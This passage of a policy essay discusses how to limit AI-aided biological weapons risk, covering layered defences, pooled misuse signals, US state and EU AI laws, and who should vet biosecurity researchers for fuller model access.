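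People who work in these laboratories may notice that a request makes no sense for its stated purpose, but robots won't detect this unless someone has designed a check for it. Teran, in *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, expects automated laboratories to need ever fewer people, and warns that current oversight depends on review by trained scientists. A laboratory for hire could instead ask who the customer is, what the experiment is for and whether an institution will vouch for it, and have a biologist review unusual projects. Drug companies might resist giving a contractor that much information about unpublished work, though many already share some of it under confidentiality agreements.

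Oversight of risky research targets people who already have skill and materials. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Belfer Center, 2026) proposes a single legal framework for high-risk biological research in the United States, with safety rules for every laboratory based on how dangerous its work is. A review committee might reject an experiment that could make a virus spread more easily, or insist on a safer way to answer the same question. Such oversight also limits what language models can learn from the literature, because a method that nobody has developed can't appear there.

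Strict oversight of virology mainly burdens defenders, since vaccine researchers and disease surveillance laboratories do much of the work. They are also easy to find and regulate, unlike an amateur in a rented room or a secret state programme. Strict oversight is therefore easier to justify for the few experiments that could create a pandemic pathogen than for virology in general.

Clean air and protective equipment work even when no one knows who the attacker is, so they help against states and insiders as well as beginners. The Belfer Center wants the United States to prepare prototype vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses, expand the capacity to supply protective equipment quickly, and monitor wastewater across the country. It also proposes a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency, modelled on its arrangement for borrowing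 commercial aircraft.

These measures don't require AI companies to withhold anything, but some would work better with the companies' help. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says that making good use of AI in biodefence will require secure access to the most advanced systems. Restrictions on models could therefore slow work on these measures.

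RAND's *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* recommends controls on both models and materials. It selected seven strategies based on their feasibility and likely impact, including removing dangerous information from models, filtering what biological design tools produce, enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment, and improving disease surveillance.

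### Blocking some attackers and deterring others

RAND developed this idea of combined defences in its August 2026 report, led by Guerra. It covers attacks roughly ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes the report's nine measures and six types of attacker, which range from a poorly equipped individual to a state that nearly matches the United States in AI and biology. According to Axios, the measures aim to manage information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attacks.

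The central claim is that society can often block a lone attacker but has to deter a state. Someone with little training may give up if a model refuses to help and a supplier rejects an order for materials. A state can get around both controls because it has its own scientists and can make its own materials, but its leaders fear retaliation against its territory and economy.

This is a sensible way to match controls to attackers, and Iraq's probable fear of retaliation partly supports it. But a wealthy group that wants a catastrophe, as Aum Shinrikyo did, may be hard to both block and deter. The remaining hope with such groups is to detect their preparations.

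RAND therefore wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warning signs. In the earlier example of a chatbot's filter, the provider flagged nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. Suppose DNA suppliers also flagged 90 per cent of those attackers and 10 per cent of those innocent users. About eight attackers and 1,000 innocent people would be on both lists. Investigators would then have about 1,000 cases to check instead of 10,000, and the share of attackers among them would rise from one in 1,100 to about one in 125. Pooling would also mean sharing information about 1,000 innocent people, so the system would need strict limits on what each organisation could see and how long it could keep the information.

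Deterring states is also difficult because a government can threaten retaliation only if it can work out who was responsible, and an engineered outbreak might at first look natural. The Belfer Center considers traditional deterrence increasingly inadequate, partly because it relies on clear attribution. It wants better forensic tools, but also puts more weight on convincing attackers that an attack would fail. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) likewise argues for building layered defences before AI-enabled weapons have proved effective. A rival's fast vaccines and clean indoor air might discourage a state from attacking. They might not stop a group that only wants to kill people, but they would still reduce the number of deaths.

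*Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), an October proposal written for the training organisation BlueDot Impact, gives more attention to what happens after a pathogen is released. It divides defence into four layers: delay, detect, withstand and combat. Limits on models belong mostly in the first. Scharfman and Strahle also expect AI to help attackers sooner than defenders, but they argue that the necessary measures exist and only lack teams to build them.

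The timetable is the weak point of all these plans. RAND estimates that its hardest measures would take more than four years to build, and several would work less well if the United States acted alone. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind hosted models, restricting hosted models would cover at most about a sixth of the time needed to build those measures.

### What the law requires of AI developers

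Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins said in September 2026 that no US policy required anyone to assess frontier or biological models for these risks. This still appears to be true at the federal level in early December. Bettelheim and Owens describe the federal arrangement as voluntary consultations between AI laboratories and officials. The November screening policy applies to DNA and the machines that make it, not to language models. The government can intervene, as it did in June when it ordered the suspension of foreign access to two Claude models, but that order didn't create a general test for new models.

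His statement is too broad if it includes state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law counts among these risks a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers must also summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. California doesn't set the test or the passing score, so a company can comply with a weak framework as long as the company is honest about it.

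New York's RAISE Act, which also covers help with biological weapons, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could find a lapse like Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic without waiting for the company to disclose it.

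The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and must test their models and report the results to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act with fines. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, though neither step would affect copies people had already downloaded.

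These laws mostly don't cover biological design tools, because they apply to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power. Most design tools use far less, even when they are more directly relevant to making a pathogen. For these tools, Inglesby's complaint also applies to the states. The Belfer Center proposes federal rules that would consider a system's biological capabilities as well as the computing power used to train it.

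These laws require companies to explain how they manage risk. None of them defines a legitimate biosecurity user, so each company chooses who gets fuller access.

### Who should decide who counts as a defender?

Companies can monitor their own users and suspend accounts quickly, but they have a commercial interest in whom they approve. Defenders also have to satisfy each company separately, so a small public health laboratory that wants to compare three models may have to apply three times.

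Separate checks can be worse for security too. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of approving an impostor. An impostor who applied to all three would have a 27 per cent chance of being approved by at least one. A single shared check of the same quality would reduce that chance to 10 per cent, but an impostor who passed it would have access to all three models.

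Governments could run a shared check, and they have information that companies lack, such as intelligence about weapons programmes. They can also impose the same rules on every company and answer to voters for the result. The DNA policy is a possible model. Under it, an official body sets the standards and tests the screening, while suppliers deal with individual customers. The Belfer Center wants a federal body such as CAISI to set standards for testing models in much the same way. It also wants tax credits and some protection from liability for companies that take extra care.

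A government might treat access as a tool of foreign policy. After the June order, a vaccine team in Kenya or Brazil would have good reason to worry about relying on permission from Washington. Officials can also be slow when they lack money, and the policy makes NIST's duties on DNA screening "subject to the availability of funding". Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over their regulator, among the risks in screening policy, and the same could happen with access to models.

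An independent body could check an applicant once and share the decision with several companies. If AI companies provided most of its funding, they might influence its decisions. The body would also lack secret intelligence unless governments shared warnings. Public health workers from poorer countries would have to help set its criteria, or it might favour famous universities as companies do.

Dividing the work seems better than giving it all to one party. Governments could set minimum safeguards and pass on specific warnings, the independent body could verify people and institutions, and each company could keep monitoring its own users. Users whom a company suspended by mistake would need a quick way to appeal, because losing access during an outbreak could lead to deaths.

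Agreeing in advance on when access should change would also help. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) argues that voluntary safeguards aren't enough and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. For example, an outbreak could trigger emergency access, and evidence that approved accounts were leaking could trigger stricter checks.
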